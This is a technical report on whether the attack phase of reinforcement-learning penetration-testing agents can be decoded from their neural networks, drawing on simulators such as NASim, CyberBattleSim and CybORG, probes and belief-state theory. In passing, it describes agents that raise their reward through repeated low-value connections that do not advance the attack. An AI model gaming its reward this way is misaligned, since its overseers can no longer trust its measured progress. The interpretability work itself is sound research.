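# Recovering the current attack phase from the neural network of a reinforcement learning security agent

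## What a trained security policy outputs, and what an attack phase is

Penetration testing means attacking a computer network with its owner's permission to find weaknesses before an intruder does. The work takes skilled people days or weeks, and for some years researchers have tried to automate parts of it with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions lead to reward. *Autonomous Penetration Testing using Reinforcement Learning* (Schwartz, 2018) describes an early version, in which a program scans and exploits machines on a simulated network and receives a score that depends on the value of the machines it reaches. Other groups train defenders that watch a network and remove intruders. The field calls the attacker the red agent and the defender the blue agent.

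Training produces a neural network that chooses actions. A human tester interrupted halfway through a job can explain that she is looking for passwords because she wants to get onto the file server next. The trained network outputs only one number for each available action. Whether its internal numbers also represent what it is trying to do and why, and whether anyone can read that information from them, is an open problem.

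### From observation to action

Reinforcement learning runs as a loop. At each step the agent receives an observation, say the result of its last scan, and picks an action. The environment changes in response and sends back a reward, which is a single number, and a new observation. A complete run is an episode. Training adjusts the network to raise the expected return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counted for less:

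G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

Training produces a policy, which is a function from observations to actions. In this report, a security policy is one trained to attack or defend a computer network, not the set of rules an organisation gives its staff.

Some agents use a policy network, which turns an observation into a probability for each action, for example 0.91 for searching the current machine, 0.06 for connecting to another and 0.03 for trying to gain administrator rights. Others use a value network. One common form is the Q-function, which Simon, Libin and Mees (2025) define in *Learning Robust Penetration Testing Policies under Partial Observability* as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on: Q(s, a) = E[G | s, a]. A trained agent of this kind normally takes the action with the highest Q. These values give a rough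 indication of how much reward is still to come, and so of how far along the attack is, but the same value can occur in quite different situations. Goel, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Black Box*, trained both kinds of agent on simulated attacks, and neither kind has an output for the phase.

A chess program sees the whole board. An attacker on an unfamiliar network sees very little of it: which machines exist, what they run and whether an exploit will work all come out bit by bit, through the attacker's own actions. This is partial observability, and the textbook response to it is a belief state, a probability for every state the network might really be in, given everything the agent has observed and done. After action a and observation o the belief b changes to

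b′(s′) ∝ O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) · b(s),

where P gives the chance of moving from state s to state s′ and O the chance of then observing o. Suppose a machine is as likely to be vulnerable as not, and an exploit works four times in five on a vulnerable machine and never on a patched one. One failure takes the probability of "vulnerable" from 50% down to about 17%, and a second takes it to about 4%. An agent that retries the exploit forever has failed to carry that history forward.

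Whether a policy can remember earlier observations depends on its architecture. A feedforward network computes its output from the current observation alone. A recurrent network has a memory because it also passes a set of internal numbers, its hidden state, from each step to the next. With less computation, a designer can instead give a feedforward network the last few observations at once, or add a running summary of past findings to each observation. Simon and colleagues compared these options on computer networks that changed between episodes. The running summary did better than both a recurrent network and a transformer, and agents that used it converged up to four times faster. The choice matters a good deal for recovering an attack phase, because a running summary puts the agent's history in its input, where it is already visible, while a recurrent agent has to hold that history in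 its hidden state.

### The simulators

Most of this research happens in three simulators, NASim, CyberBattleSim and CybORG. None of the attacks touches a real machine in training.

NASim, the Network Attack Simulator, grew out of Schwartz's thesis and is used to train red agents. Simon and colleagues describe the network's state as a table with one row per host. Each row gives the host's address, whether the agent has discovered it, can reach it or has compromised it, whether it counts as sensitive, the agent's access level, and the host's operating system, services and processes. One extra row records whether the last action succeeded or met a connection, permission or other error. The actions are scans, exploits and privilege escalations, and in Simon and colleagues' version the agent wins by gaining full control of two sensitive hosts. Only four of a host's entries can change during an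 episode (discovered, reachable, compromised, access level), so those four columns show all the visible progress of an attack. NASim can give the agent the full table at the start or make the agent fill it in by scanning. Simon and colleagues complain that most published work on automated penetration testing has assumed the full view.

CyberBattleSim also trains red agents, but it starts them later in the attack. In Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021), the attacker already controls one machine and tries to capture more. The agent sees the part of the network it has uncovered so far and has three kinds of action: attack the machine it is on, attack another machine remotely, or connect to one. The reward reflects the value of what it captures, so a database server brings a larger reward than a test machine. A scripted defender detects intrusions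 with preset probabilities and wipes the infected machines. *CybORG* (2021) points out that the experimenter can include this defender but cannot train it. Microsoft also notes that agents have to store and retrieve stolen credentials, which is difficult because reinforcement learning agents typically have no internal memory.

CybORG supports training both red and blue agents, but the best-known work with it trains blue ones. *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023) analyses CAGE Challenge 2, a public competition in which the blue agent defends a small factory network and chooses among 145 actions at each step. It can monitor the network, examine one host closely, plant decoys, remove an intruder or restore a machine to a clean state. At each step it loses 0.1 points for each ordinary host the attacker fully controls, except the attacker's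 permanent foothold, and 1 point for each server the attacker fully controls. It also loses 1 point whenever it restores a machine and 10 points whenever the attacker disrupts the operational server, which runs the factory's operations. The red agents follow hand-written rules. One heads straight for the operational server using prior knowledge of the network, another works through each subnet host by host, and a third does nothing.

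It is easy to confuse a red agent's attack phase with a blue agent's estimate of it. The phase describes what the red agent is doing, so if it exists in any neural network, it exists in the red agent's. A blue agent has no attack phase. At most, its network contains an estimate, based on alerts, of how far the attacker has got, and that estimate can be wrong even when the network works correctly. The red agents in CAGE Challenge 2 have no neural networks, so decoding a blue agent there would reveal nothing about red networks. Several of the submitted blue agents include a selector that works out which red agent is attacking and picks a defender trained against it, but this estimates the attacker's identity rather than its phase. In CAGE Challenge 4, "mission phase" has a different meaning. It is a stage of the defended organisation's own operation, and it determines which zones of the computer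 network may communicate with each other.

### Three ways to divide an attack into phases

An attack phase is a label that people give to a stretch of an attack. Simulators and networks don't inherently divide attacks into phases, so a claim to have recovered "the phase" depends on whose list of phases the researcher used.

Simon and colleagues divide a penetration tester's workflow into reconnaissance, vulnerability scanning, exploitation, privilege escalation and documentation. Documentation means writing the report, which has no counterpart in a simulator. Schwartz describes something closer to a loop than a straight line, in which the tester gathers information, uses it to break into a machine, and starts again from that machine until they compromise the target.

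The Cyber Kill Chain is a fixed sequence of seven phases. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), working at Lockheed Martin, define them in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, based on intrusions that the company's response team saw between 2004 and 2010. The phases are reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. They argue that if an intruder has to pass through every phase, a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Lockheed Martin's *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®* still presents the model as a list of what adversaries must complete. But Hutchins and colleagues place movement between machines in the seventh phase. A CyberBattleSim agent begins after the break-in, so under this scheme its phase label is the same for the whole episode and there is nothing to recover.

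MITRE ATT&CK, a catalogue of attacker behaviour maintained by the American non-profit MITRE, is the scheme that suits these agents best. It sorts behaviour by tactic, which is the reason for an action, such as discovery, credential access, lateral movement or privilege escalation. According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, tactics have no set order, unlike the phases of the Kill Chain, and some may never occur in a given intrusion, because an attacker's goals change during the operation. For example, an attacker who has just moved to a new machine may well go back to discovery.

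Two features of ATT&CK make it hard to label attack phases cleanly. The first is that one technique can belong to several tactics, which Strom, Applebaum and colleagues (2018) describe in *MITRE ATT&CK®* as tags. For example, an attacker can schedule a task on a machine to keep a foothold there, and some versions of this technique also raise the attacker's privileges, so the action alone does not determine the tactic. The second is that the list of tactics changes. The first public release, in 2015, had 9 tactics for business networks, and papers from a couple of years ago give 14. In April 2026 MITRE split one of those, Defense Evasion, into Stealth and Defense Impairment (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026), and the current number is 15 (*Updates*, October 2026). Label sets from before and after the split therefore differ on the steps that used to count as Defense Evasion.

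Whichever list of phases is used, an attack can be in different phases on different hosts. Kiely and colleagues describe the red agent's kill chain in CAGE Challenge 2 as five steps: find the hosts on a subnet, find a host's services, exploit one, gain full control, and disrupt the host. Most of these steps apply to one host at a time. An attacker can have full control of one machine when it has only scanned the next, so the "current phase" of the whole attack depends on which machine the labeller looks at. A labeller can avoid this problem by classifying the agent's current action by its purpose, as ATT&CK does, because the action has a target and a purpose even when the agent's progress across the network is uneven.

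### The 2024 statement of the problem

Li, Dai and Yan (2024) write in the introduction to *Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine* that a trained penetration-testing policy cannot explicitly identify the phase or situation it is in, or the direction it should take next. Training might have put that awareness into the network, but "it remains challenging to extract such information by decoding the neural networks." They list this as one of three weaknesses of the field, along with slow learning and the difficulty of writing a good reward. They responded by building an agent guided by an explicit record of its current subtask, which leaves the decoding problem unsolved.

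Li and colleagues say only that the phase could be in the network. They offer this as a reason for their design, not as a measured result.

Goel and colleagues write that developers of red agents usually look at reward curves and success rates, but an agent can raise its reward by repeating a low-value connection that does nothing for the attack. A coherent intrusion and pointless repetition may be hard to tell apart from the reward curve. A reliable reading of the phase would help, since an agent that stays in one phase for a hundred steps is probably stuck.

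### Three hosts and four phases

A small invented computer network helps explain what reading the phase would mean. It has three hosts: a workstation A, a file server B and a database C. A red agent starts on A with an ordinary user's rights, and its goal is to gain administrator rights on C. The agent can search its current host (which turns up one address or password at a time), connect to another host, or try to elevate its rights.

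Four of ATT&CK's tactics serve as the phases, and the label goes by what the agent needs next, as far as its own findings show. If it needs the address of another host, the phase is discovery. If it has the address but no password, the phase is credential access. With both in hand it is in lateral movement, and when the missing item is administrator rights on a host it has already entered, it is in privilege escalation. A successful attack runs like this:

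| Step | Action | Result | Phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search A | Address of B | Discovery |
| 2 | Search A | Password for B | Credential access |
| 3 | Connect to B | Ordinary rights on B | Lateral movement |
| 4 | Search B | Address of C | Discovery |
| 5 | Search B | Refused: needs administrator rights | Credential access |
| 6 | Elevate on B | Administrator rights on B | Privilege escalation |
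| 7 | Search B | Password for C | Credential access |
| 8 | Connect to C | Ordinary rights on C | Lateral movement |
| 9 | Elevate on C | Administrator rights on C | Privilege escalation |

The agent returns to every phase at least once. Its action doesn't identify the phase either, because it searches in both discovery and credential access. The label for step 5 depends on what the labeller can see. Someone who could see the true state of the network would say that the agent already needed administrator rights, but the agent's own findings up to then pointed only to a missing password.

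Now suppose the agent observes only the result of its last action, without the name of the host. After both step 3 and step 8, it receives the same message saying that it has connected with ordinary rights, but it should search in one case and elevate in the other. A feedforward network cannot distinguish the two cases, but a recurrent network can, as can a feedforward network whose observation includes a list of everything found so far.

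### Predicted, represented, used

To say that such an agent "has the phase in its network" can mean three things, and they need different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the phase can be predicted from the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. To test this, a researcher runs the agent many times, records the activations, labels each step with its phase and trains a simple classifier to predict the phase from the activations, without changing the network. A linear classifier used this way is called a linear probe. In the three-host network, a good score would be easy to get. An agent that always meets the same three hosts can memorise the nine moves, and then its activations need only track the step number, which determines the phase exactly. The same concern applies to real simulators, and Microsoft warns that partial observability does not stop an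 agent from memorising a fixed sequence of actions.

The claim that the neural network represents the phase is stronger. It requires a pattern in the activations that follows the phase itself, not the step count, the last result or the number of hosts captured. The same pattern should mark credential access at steps 2, 5 and 7, even though the host or the agent's rights differ. It should also mark credential access in a computer network of five hosts where step 5 falls in a different phase.

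The strongest claim is that the network uses the phase to choose its actions. To test this, the researcher has to intervene, which means changing the activations and watching what the agent does. At step 2, for example, the agent is about to search A for a password, and the researcher could overwrite the pattern for credential access with the one for lateral movement. If the choice of action depends on that pattern, the agent should now try to connect to B, even though it has no password for B yet. If it keeps searching A, the pattern was there and the probe read it correctly, but this decision did not depend on it. At some steps the agent has little need to distinguish the phases. It searches A at both step 1 and step 2, which belong to different phases, and a network that did not distinguish those phases would choose the same actions.

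## Theory: when the phase must be in the network and when it need not be

Reinforcement learning never requires a network to identify the attack phase explicitly. Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, which depends on the weights only through the agent's actions. Two networks that choose the same actions in the same situations therefore earn the same return, even if their internal computations differ. One might have four units, one per phase, while another might spread the same distinctions over two hundred units in a pattern that is hard to recognise, or not make those distinctions at all.

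So a network contains the phase only if the agent's observations already contain it or the agent needs it to do the task well.

### When the observation already shows the phase

Some agents receive the phase in their input, for example through a running summary of their findings or, in NASim, a view of the full table. Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2024) point out in *Provable Representation with Efficient Planning for Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* that when an agent sees the full state, the optimal policy needs no memory, because the best action depends only on the current state.

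When an agent's input already contains the phase, a probe may predict the phase correctly 98% of the time and still reveal little about the agent. Even an untrained network with random weights would usually pass on enough of its input for a probe to do well.

A short window of recent observations can have the same effect. Zhang and colleagues call a problem L-decodable if the last L observations, with the actions between them, give the same belief state as the whole history. In the three-host network, an agent that sees only the results of its actions has the same last two results before step 4 and step 9: it found a password, then it connected. The result before those differs (an address in one case, administrator rights in the other), so a window of three is enough for an agent that follows the nine moves. A feedforward network that receives the last three results has the phase in its input.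 This would fail if the agent wasted moves, because three fruitless searches in a row push the useful results out of the window.

### When the agent has to remember the phase

A recurrent agent that sees only its latest result gets the same input when it arrives on B as when it arrives on C. If its hidden state is also the same both times, it will behave the same way, although it should search on B and escalate its privileges on C.

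An unused password raises the same problem. Li and colleagues include "has unused credentials" among the events that matter in a penetration test. An agent that found a password ten steps ago may have good reason to connect somewhere, while an agent without one should keep looking, even if the two agents' latest scans are identical.

*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) quantifies how much performance an agent loses by forgetting. Older theory shows that an agent can act optimally by tracking beliefs, but not that it has to. Nayebi assumes that the agent performs well and derives which distinctions its memory must then contain. The agent bets on whether a particular observation will occur if particular actions follow. Its regret is the share of the best achievable success rate that it loses.

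Suppose an agent bets on whether searching the current host will turn up an address, and the chance is 80% after step 3 and 20% after step 8. An agent whose memory distinguishes the two cases bets yes after step 3 and no after step 8, and wins 80% of the time. An agent with the same memory in both cases must bet yes with the same probability p each time. It wins 0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) of the time after step 3 and 0.2p + 0.8(1 − p) after step 8. These average to 50% for any p, so its regret is 1 − 0.5/0.8 = 37.5%.

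More generally, suppose the chance of "yes" is at least ½ + m after one history and at most ½ − m after another, and the agent's memory confuses the two. If a fraction f of the evaluation consists of such cases, then

average regret ≥ f · 2m / (1 + 2m).

With m = 0.3 and f = 1, this gives the 37.5% in the example. Nayebi derives a corollary about regimes, which are hidden conditions that change which bet is right. If two regimes can produce the same latest observation but a confident bet reverses between them, an agent with low regret must distinguish them in memory. An attack phase that changes the best action is very close to a regime in this sense.

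The theorem doesn't transfer directly to red agents. It concerns agents that do well across a family of bets, whereas a red agent usually pursues one reward. It also covers only distinctions that the bets test. Finally, it guarantees that the memory differs between the two cases, but a linear probe may not be able to find the difference.

### When the network can merge two phases

A network can treat two phases as one if they require the same action now and the same actions later. The two searches of A, at steps 1 and 2, are an example, because nothing afterwards depends on which phase the agent was in. In either phase, the agent should search again if it finds an address and connect if it finds a password.

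The network can merge discovery and credential access here only because the agent always finds addresses before passwords. If a password could come first, the agent would have to remember whether it already had the address, since it can't connect without one. The two phases would still call for the same immediate action, but their later actions could differ, and an agent whose network merged them would eventually try to connect to a host it hadn't found.

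This attack requires only one bit of memory. The latest result determines the best action at every step except after a connection, when the agent has to know whether it is on B or C. To know that, it only has to remember whether it had connected before. A network could win every time with that one bit, without storing anything like a list of phases.

Nayebi proves more generally that if two agents have vanishing regret and keep only the distinctions that confident bets require, their memories divide histories in the same way, up to relabelling. That division need not match ATT&CK's. Researchers who convert recurrent policies into finite-state machines have seen this kind of merging in practice.

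### How much any decoder can recover

Information theory sets an upper limit on decoding. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty in bits. Four equally likely phases have an entropy of 2 bits, because two yes-or-no questions are enough to identify one. The mutual information I(X; Y) is the number of bits by which knowing Y reduces the uncertainty about X. For a trained network whose weights no longer change, the data-processing inequality gives

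I(phase; activations) ≤ I(phase; history),

where the history is everything the agent has observed and done so far in the episode. The network computes its activations from the history. That computation can lose information about the phase, or rearrange it into a more convenient form, but it can't add any. The same goes for the probe, which works from the activations and can't know more about the phase than they contain.

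The limit is tighter for a feedforward network, because its activations depend only on the current observation rather than the whole history. If steps 4 and 9 follow the same message, no probe on such a network can distinguish the discovery phase at step 4 from the privilege escalation phase at step 9. The limit also depends on how the phases are labeled. A label for step 5 based on the true state of the computer network can contain information that is missing from the agent's history, and failing to recover that information is not an error in the probe.

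Now suppose the four phases are equally likely, and the network merges discovery and credential access completely. Half the time the activations identify the phase and no uncertainty remains. The other half of the time they leave two equally likely phases, which is 1 bit of uncertainty:

H(phase | activations) = ½ · 0 + ½ · 1 = 0.5 bit.

The activations therefore hold 1.5 of the 2 bits. The best possible decoder is always right about lateral movement and privilege escalation and has to guess between the other two, so it is right ½ · 1 + ½ · ½ = 75% of the time. A larger decoder or more data would not help. (In the actual nine steps the phases are not quite equally common, and the figures come to 0.54 bit and 7 right out of 9, or 78%.)

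In this example, the next action alone is enough to identify the phase 75% of the time, compared with 25% for blind guessing. Connecting always means lateral movement, elevating always means privilege escalation, and searching could mean either of the other two phases. Every policy network has to compute its next action, so a probe that scores 75% here may have found only that action rather than a representation of the phase.

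Real networks rarely merge phases this cleanly. Keeping a faint trace of a useless distinction does not change the return, so training does little to remove the trace. Activations are also continuous, so different inputs nearly always produce slightly different activations.

To predict returns accurately, a value network must also distinguish phases that have different expected returns, even if the best action is the same. Suppose the only reward is 100 points for the ninth step, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. The expected return is then about 43 points at step 1 and 48 at step 2. A Q-network that merged the two steps would get their values wrong, even though it would still choose to search in both. A probe may therefore get a perfect score by using a difference between phases that has no effect on the agent's behaviour.

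### Belief states and what they leave out

The classical theory has a definite candidate for what a good memory should hold, which is the belief state. It is a sufficient statistic for action: once the agent has the belief, the rest of the history can't improve its choice. In symbols,

Q*(history, a) = Q*(belief, a),

where Q* is the Q-function of the best possible policy. The reason is that future rewards and observations depend on the past only through the network's current true state, and the belief already contains everything the history reveals about that state. The agent can also update the belief from the last action and the new observation, so it never has to store the history itself.

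A belief that is enough for choosing actions may not be enough for identifying the phase. An agent can learn from a scan or from two failed exploits that a machine is probably patched. If both routes lead to the same belief, the best next action is the same, and the agent can forget which route it took. But an analyst who labels phases by what the agent has been doing would label the two cases differently, and that difference could not be recovered from a memory that held only the belief.

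Exact beliefs are rarely practical. If each of twenty hosts may or may not be vulnerable, an exact belief needs a probability for each of about a million possible states. *State Trace Rationale As Auxiliary Task in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual compromise, in which deep reinforcement learning replaces the exact belief with a learned vector that summarises the history. However, the learned vector is not guaranteed to match the belief closely.

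### What a linear memory can hold

In a linear recurrent network, a popular kind of memory, each new hidden state is a matrix times the old one, plus a term computed from the latest input. Bayes' rule is not linear, so in general such a memory can't reproduce the belief. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Eberhard and colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which it can, or nearly can.

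They work with logits, which are the logarithms of the belief's probabilities up to a shared constant. The exact update is

wₖ = log(P exp(wₖ₋₁)) + log(likelihood of the new observation),

where the matrix P holds the transition probabilities for the last action. Suppose each action moves every state to exactly one other state, and no two states end up in the same place. Then P only shuffles the entries of the vector, the logarithm and the exponential cancel, and the first term becomes P wₖ₋₁. That is linear, so the memory holds the belief exactly, with one number per state.

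Their other result allows a small probability ε that the system departs from this pattern. For this they construct a filter that gradually discounts old evidence:

wₖ = (1 − δ) P wₖ₋₁ + δ log(likelihood of the new observation).

The filter's guess is the state with the highest value. If δ shrinks in proportion to 1/log(1/ε), the long-run share of wrong guesses is at most about κ ε log(1/ε), where κ is a constant. As ε goes to zero, the error vanishes at the same rate as for the best possible nonlinear decoder. The proof assumes that every observation can occur in every state and that no two states have the same distribution of observations.

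Attack simulators violate several of these conditions. Exploiting a vulnerable machine and exploiting a machine the agent already controls both end with a compromised machine, so two different states lead to the same one. An exploit that fails one time in five gives an ε of 0.2, which isn't small. In the three-host network, the agent receives the same message whether it arrives on B or on C.

Zhao and colleagues also built these filters from known rules, so the proofs show what a linear memory can hold, but not whether it would learn to do so in training. They tested this in a small game with 12 positions on a ring, in which the agent sees only which of four beacons is strongest. Agents with the exact belief earned the highest returns. A standard linear memory trained from scratch needed 256 hidden numbers to match a trainable version of the filter that used 12.

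A linear probe could have trouble recovering the phase even from a perfect copy of the logits. A phase covers many states, and its probability is the sum of their probabilities, which is not a linear function of the logits.

### What trained memories hold

Lambrechts, Bolland and Ernst (2022), in *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments*, trained five kinds of recurrent Q-network on small tasks with known rules and estimated the mutual information between hidden state and belief during training. In one task, the T-Maze, the agent learns at the start whether a treasure lies up or down, walks along a corridor of length 50, and has to turn toward the treasure at the end. The belief in this task has an entropy of log₂ 102 ≈ 6.67 bits. The best agents reached about 6.5 bits of mutual information, and no network below 5 bits earned the maximum return.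 Mutual information and return were also correlated in a maze with random slips and on a simulated mountainside.

The best networks trained on the T-Maze do not merge everything they could. To act optimally, the agent has to remember only its first observation, which is 1 bit. These networks held more than six bits, and most of that information must concern the agent's position in the corridor, where the right move is always to keep walking. Lambrechts and colleagues note that estimating Q-values generally takes a richer summary of the history than choosing the best action does, which would explain the extra information.

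They also added random quantities that the agent could partly observe but that did not affect the reward. Information about these fell during training and kept falling long after the policy was optimal, but much remained. With four such quantities, one type of network still held more bits about them than about the maze. So a fact may be decodable from an optimal agent even if it is useless to the agent. The estimator was a neural network that could use any pattern in the hidden state, so these figures do not show how much a linear probe could recover.

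Leeftink, Hinne and van Gerven (2026) argue in *Hidden States as Value Gradients* that the hidden state needs only the part of the belief that the best action depends on. In continuous control, that part is the gradient of the value function, which is how much the expected future cost would change with a small change in each state variable. They trained six kinds of recurrent policy to steady a small oscillating system that the agent could only partly observe. Depending on the architecture, linear models fitted to the hidden states explained 81% to 96% of the variance in the true state and 73% to 91% of the variance in the gradient.

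The second range is less impressive than it looks, because a linear model given the true state explains 87% on optimal runs. Under training for reward alone, only one of the six architectures clearly beat what good state tracking would have given. When Leeftink and colleagues added a training term that pushed the hidden state towards the gradient, five of the six did. What the networks encoded depended more on the training objective than on the type of memory. An attack simulator has discrete states and no such gradient, but training for reward alone may well be a weak way to get the phase into the hidden state too.

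### Next action, subgoal and plan

Li and colleagues wanted to know the agent's direction as well as its phase. "Direction" can mean the next action, a subgoal or a plan. At step 4 of the three-host attack, the next action is to search B. A subgoal is a condition the agent is working towards over several steps, such as getting onto C. A plan is an ordered sequence of actions that the network represents before the agent carries it out, such as finding C's address, gaining administrator rights on B, taking the password and connecting.

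The next action is always recoverable, since the network must compute it to produce its output. The network need not represent the other two at all. A driver can cross a country by following the sign at each junction, although no sign contains the route, and a policy can work in the same way. Training has already adjusted its values so that searching B scores highest at step 4. Once the result of that search changes the input or the hidden state, another action scores highest. An observer who sees only the actions can't tell nine good reactions in a row from a planned attack.

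Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, show when something more than good reactions is necessary. They consider agents that accept many different goals, each an ordered sequence of up to n subgoals. If such an agent's success rate is always within a fraction δ of the best possible, then its choices across goals reveal the environment's transition probabilities, with an error of at most

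√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

for a transition of probability P. Take an exploit that works 80% of the time and an agent with δ = 0.1. With sequences of 50 subgoals, the error is at most about 0.09. With sequences of two it can be 0.6, which is almost no information. For agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, Richens and colleagues prove that the policy need not contain any information about the transition probabilities.

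This result is about world models rather than plans, and Richens and colleagues say that their proof doesn't show the agent using its model to plan. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state and can pursue many goals, while a typical red agent sees part of a network and learns one goal. The paper cites experiments in which agents trained without an explicit model seem to plan anyway, so plans can arise. But no theorem shows that a red agent with a single reward must have a plan. If a researcher looks for one and finds nothing, the decoder may be too weak or the agent may not have a plan.

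## Phases inferred from the agent's behaviour

A researcher can assign phases to an attack without looking inside the policy network, because the simulator logs every action and its result, and the network's outputs, such as its Q-values, are available at every step. These labels take little work to produce. Researchers also need labels to train a probe on the network's activations, and any errors in the labels carry over to the probe.

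### Counting captured machines

Goel and colleagues divided attacks in CyberBattleSim by how much of the network the red agent had captured. Their compromise ratio at step t is

C_t = (compromised nodes at step t) / (all nodes in the network).

A step belongs to the early phase if C_t is below 0.5 and to the late phase otherwise. An agent was expected to probe cautiously in the early phase, and to escalate privileges, move laterally and target valuable machines in the late phase.

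They used four networks. CTF has 12 nodes and several routes through it. CC22, CC100 and CC500 are chains of 22, 100 and 500 nodes, in which each captured node gives access to the next and the last one holds a valuable flag. The main agent was a deep Q-network. It earned more reward in the late phase on every network, including when Goel and colleagues moved the threshold to 0.3 or 0.7:

| Network | Early / late, threshold 0.3 | Early / late, threshold 0.5 | Early / late, threshold 0.7 |
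|---|---|---|---|
| CTF | 146.82 / 223.41 | 185.30 / 215.75 | 203.94 / 216.73 |
| CC22 | 229.63 / 361.87 | 290.47 / 335.43 | 321.48 / 341.92 |
| CC100 | 271.34 / 528.63 | 335.36 / 500.87 | 391.52 / 458.37 |
| CC500 | 321.43 / 649.82 | 385.29 / 610.61 | 448.37 / 564.91 |

The paper describes these figures as mean cumulative reward. The early and late figures for a network add up to roughly the same total at each threshold (971, 996 and 1,013 in CC500), so they look like the reward earned within each phase, not a running total.

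If so, the gap may come from the network's layout and not from the agent. The most valuable node is at the end of each chain, so any agent that reaches it earns a large reward late, whether or not it changed its strategy. Goel and colleagues found the same pattern when they repeated the split with Proximal Policy Optimisation (PPO), a training method that adjusts action probabilities directly instead of learning Q-values. The pattern is therefore unlikely to be a quirk of Q-learning, but the layout could still explain it, because the PPO agent attacked the same networks. A better comparison would be a random agent, with its reward split in the same way.

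The figures for the 0.7 threshold are also puzzling. Goel and colleagues list only 12 of CC22's 22 nodes as exploitable. An agent that captured all 12 would reach a ratio of 0.55, or 0.59 if its starting machine counts separately, so the late phase should be empty at 0.7, but the table lists a late-phase reward of 341.92. In CC100 and CC500, 70% of the nodes are exploitable, so the late phase should begin only when the agent has captured almost all of them. Goel and colleagues may have divided by the number of exploitable nodes, although their definition uses all nodes.

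Even a correct ratio gives little information about the attack phase if "phase" means tactic. In the three-host network, the agent holds one host during steps 1 to 3 and at least two from then on. The early phase therefore contains one step each of discovery, credential access and lateral movement, while the late phase contains all four tactics. Knowing whether a step is early or late removes only about 0.17 of the 1.97 bits of uncertainty about its tactic.

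The ratio also depends on the size of the network, which the agent may not know. An agent that has captured 11 machines is halfway through CC22 but only 2% of the way through CC500. If it had seen the same things in both networks, no probe could recover the difference from its activations. The ratio can also fall, as when Goel and colleagues added a simulated defender in another experiment that restored each compromised node with probability 0.3. An attack can then return to the early phase even after the agent has discovered most of the network.

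### Change within an attack and change over training

A red agent's behaviour changes on two timescales. Within one attack, it may search at step 4 and connect at step 8. Over training, it may also change what it does at a given step, so that by its fortieth episode it does something at step 4 that it never did in its first. Attack phases occur on the shorter timescale, but Goel and colleagues often move between the two. For example, they interpret the higher late-phase reward as a shift from exploration to exploitation "as training advances."

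Much of the exploration early in training comes from the training procedure. By default, the Q-network agent took a random action 90% of the time at first, and this rate fell to 10% over 5,000 steps, so early in training it would try many different actions regardless of what it had learned. The phase experiment on CTF and CC22 ran for 20 episodes of 200 steps, or 4,000 steps at most, so under that schedule the rate would still have been above 10% when the experiment ended.

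Goel and colleagues also tracked Q-values over 40 episodes of training, averaging each action's Q-value over all the states the agent had visited. The averages started low and close together, and later one action's average rose above the others. In CTF, this action was a probe that checks whether a host runs Linux, and it led by episode 25. In CC22 and CC100, it was cracking a password store on a Windows machine, which led by episode 35. In CC500, it was a probe for Windows, which led by episode 40. Goel and colleagues conclude that the agent learned to rely on stolen credentials in the two smaller chains and to put reconnaissance first in the largest.

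An action can have the highest average Q-value even if the agent never chooses it in any state. Suppose an agent has two exploits, and each is right in one of two situations. The right exploit has a Q-value of 100. A harmless probe has a Q-value of 95, because it only delays the right exploit by one step and the discount factor is 0.95, the value Goel and colleagues used. The wrong exploit causes the same delay and a 15-point penalty, so its Q-value is 80. Averaged over both situations, the probe's Q-value is 95 and each exploit's is 90, but an agent that always picks the action with the highest Q-value never uses the probe.

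Something similar may have happened in CTF. Goel and colleagues had a simulated defender disable the Linux probe partway through training. The agent's temporal-difference error, the gap between its Q-value and the estimate it gets one step later, rose about sevenfold, but its reward dipped only briefly. They attribute the recovery to the agent switching to other actions. That may be right, but reward would also have recovered if the probe had never contributed much.

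They also grouped training episodes by how strongly different inputs counted for or against the agent's choices. They found three groups, which they call failure-dominated, exploratory and goal-directed. Because each group consists of whole episodes, an episode's group indicates how far the agent's learning had progressed, but not which phase an attack had reached at a given moment.

The network's outputs are better at showing that something has gone wrong. Goel and colleagues tracked the entropy of the PPO agent's action probabilities on CC500. This entropy is near zero when the agent nearly always picks the same action. It stayed high for 18 episodes, then collapsed between episodes 19 and 25, while the reward was still improving. The reward fell afterwards. From episode 28 until training ended at episode 50, the agent's preferred action was to connect to a Git service, which hosts code.

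The phase of the Git connection is hard to determine. When Goel and colleagues compare PPO with Q-learning, they count it among the "critical pivoting actions" in CC500, which would make it lateral movement. In their introduction, the same connection is an example of a low-value action that only raises the reward. The action's name fits both descriptions, so choosing between them requires checking whether the connection gave the agent anything new.

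### Judging actions by their results

In *Interpreting Agent Behaviors in Reinforcement-Learning-Based Cyber-Battle Simulation Platforms*, Claypoole, Cheung and colleagues (2025) analysed two open-source blue agents from CAGE Challenge 2, both trained with deep reinforcement learning, defending against the competition's scripted attackers. The simulator's full state is too complicated to follow step by step, so they simplified the states and actions, tracked each host's condition, and logged important events, such as when an attacker infiltrated a host and when the defender removed the intruder. Such a log might show that the attacker exploited a server at step 12, that the blue agent cleared it at step 13, and that nothing else happened to that server in the episode.

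Claypoole and colleagues report that the defenders generally cleared an infiltration within one or two steps, though elsewhere in the paper they write "a few time steps." They also found that certain important actions were ineffective between 40% and 99% of the time.

An analyst who labels phases by action names alone would therefore often label things that didn't happen. In step 5 of the three-host attack, for example, the agent searches B for a password and the host denies the request. The agent's purpose is still credential access, but an analyst who labels by results would see no progress. Researchers can reasonably label by either purpose or result, as long as they say which.

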